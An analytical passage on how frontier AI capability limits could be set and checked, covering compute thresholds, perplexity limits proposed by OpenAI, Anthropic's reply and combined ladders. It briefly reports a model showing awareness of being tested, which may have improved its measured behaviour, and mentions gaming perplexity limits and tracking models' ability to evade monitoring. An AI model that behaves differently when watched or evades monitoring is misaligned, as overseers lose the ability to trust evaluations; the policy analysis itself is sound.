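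The way testers run a model also affects its score. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. A limit at 178 would separate the two models, perhaps only because of this difference in setup.

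### A compute threshold, worked through

Compute is the easiest of these quantities to calculate. For a typical language model, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to improve the model.

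Take a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

The result is six times the limit of 10²⁵ in Anthropic's proposal to Congress, but 60% of the limit of 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. Two inspectors with the training records would agree on both points. Neither comparison would show whether the model could plan a biological attack or hack into a bank. A model a tenth of the size, trained on ten times as much text, would have the same figure but might have quite different abilities.

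A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world. Jared Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

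McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Compute is therefore easy to measure only for people who can see the company's records.

The Frontier Model Forum concluded in 2025 that compute thresholds were at best an initial filter for finding models that deserve closer examination. Compute is better suited to this than to identifying which models are dangerous. A filter can flag some harmless models as long as a more careful test follows, but it fails if developers can build dangerous models using less compute than the threshold.

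*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a different kind of compute limit, on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computers, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In one example, a company cuts the share from 64% to 19% and uses the rest for other work, such as serving customers and safety research. A percentage is easy to state, but the auditor would have to decide which experiments count toward it. A study of how models reason, for example, could make them both safer and more capable.

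### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it used "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic could still apply safeguards as a precaution, as it did for Opus 4, but the ambiguity made it harder to persuade others to act. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak argument for asking competitors to accept burdensome restrictions.

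Holden Karnofsky went further and concluded that imagining a single "risk line" had been a mistake. Such a line would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks on the public, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments around the world to act. He thinks these are two different points, possibly very far apart.

This ambiguity is a problem for any limit that depends on a dangerous ability nobody can test directly, whether the limit stands alone or is one of several levels. A regulator enforcing the rule "No company may release a model that can seriously help a novice make a biological weapon" would need the same tests that left Anthropic unsure about Opus 4, even though the rule is worded as a bright line.

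A ladder has more boundaries, so more results can be in doubt. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro is almost seven points wide. If a scale had a new level every five points, at least one boundary would always fall within a range that wide, and a company could dispute nearly every result. Gemini 3 Pro would be clearly below a single line at 170. That result would be more certain but less informative, because a far weaker model would get the same one.

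Levels work better than a single line when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, because a company has less reason to resist a level with affordable safeguards than a line that means "stop". A compute threshold avoids this doubt by counting operations instead of assessing danger. The inspectors in the earlier example would be sure that the model had used more than 10²⁵ operations, but they might still doubt whether that made it dangerous.

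### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measurable line on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, where a lower score means better prediction.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November. According to Constantin, they want AI companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to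 a company that broke the rules.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after seeing the earlier tokens. If a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, their average negative logarithm is about 0.805, and exp(0.805) is about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens.

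The average before the final step, 0.805, is the log-perplexity. Researchers also call it the loss, or "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Companies then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. He proposed that companies commit not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

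OpenAI could soon reach the 0.70 limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's log-perplexity is 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

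### Can outsiders check a perplexity limit?

A bright line based on perplexity would depend on which text the tester uses, even though perplexity is a single number that a computer can calculate. OpenAI measured its models on data from its own codebase, which competitors do not have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the company admits the sample is small.

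Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. One company divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token. The other divides it into 1,750 and reports 0.69, so only the second would have crossed a limit at 0.70.

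Several people at OpenAI replied that this was easy to correct, for example by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But no such correction is in place. Anthropic has since reported a loss of 0.225 for its best internal model, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.732 because the two are on different scales.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and the model complies with any perplexity limit. This trick would be easy to notice, but a company could find subtler ones, so auditors would have to examine its training methods and data. They might also have to retrain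 the model briefly to check for hidden abilities.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They think the third party could fairly easily create a shared test text, and that companies could improve the rule as people found ways around it.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

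Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The last column below adds a hypothetical limit at 0.89.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Would a limit at 0.89 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |
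| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow two models that are more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes the same problem with GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but scores 22 points apart. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

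Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap using reasoning models that anyone can download. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as at the frontier of these downloadable models, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Under a strict limit, companies would also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

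The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. Customers pay for a useful product and do not care about its loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could catch more easily than a manipulated loss.

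He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be less safe. Anthropic tested four models that went through the second stage of training together. The largest, Fable 5.2, had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, at 2.67, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the highest, at 3.19. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

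Kaplan's company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and calculates the index he prefers. But his strongest evidence against a loss limit comes from OpenAI's figures, and Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his own proposal. Pachocki had also suggested basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest.

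Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and also track models' abilities after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures reflect the danger better than perplexity alone, but they are harder to state, and somebody would have to decide what to do when one crosses its limit and the others do not.

### Could a ladder include one fixed limit?

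A company or regulator can combine a bright line with named levels, for example by using a compute threshold to decide which models need testing and a level to report the result. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the 500-billion-parameter model would have to be tested for dangerous abilities. If the tests were inconclusive, the company might apply ASL-3. An auditor could check from the training records whether the model had crossed the threshold, and nobody would have to claim that 10²⁵ operations made a model dangerous. The choice of level would be as hard to verify as it is now.

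The ladder could also include an absolute ban, such as a rule that no AI system may disable its own monitoring. The public could remember the ban and leave the levels to specialists. For this to work, no level should have a name that sounds like a ban. OpenAI's "Critical" does sound like one, as the release of GPT-6 Astra showed.

A waiting period would be easier to verify than either. Kaplan supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. If the rule were 14 days, an auditor would only need to compare two dates. The rule would apply to every new frontier model, so no one would first have to decide whether a model was dangerous, and testers would have time to find out.

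OpenAI's "evolving limits" are a kind of ladder. Pachocki hopes the first limit will lead to a series, so each would be a bright line only until companies met the condition for moving it. By Schelling's reasoning, people are less likely to respect a limit they expect to move, unless the condition is as easy to recognise as the limit. One condition Pachocki gives as an example is a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Companies could agree on a model's exact perplexity and still argue about whether the new tool was good enough.

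All of these combinations also need someone outside the company to see models before release. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. The public knows this only because Kaplan chose to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Those evaluators could check a compute record, a waiting period or the safeguards behind an ASL.
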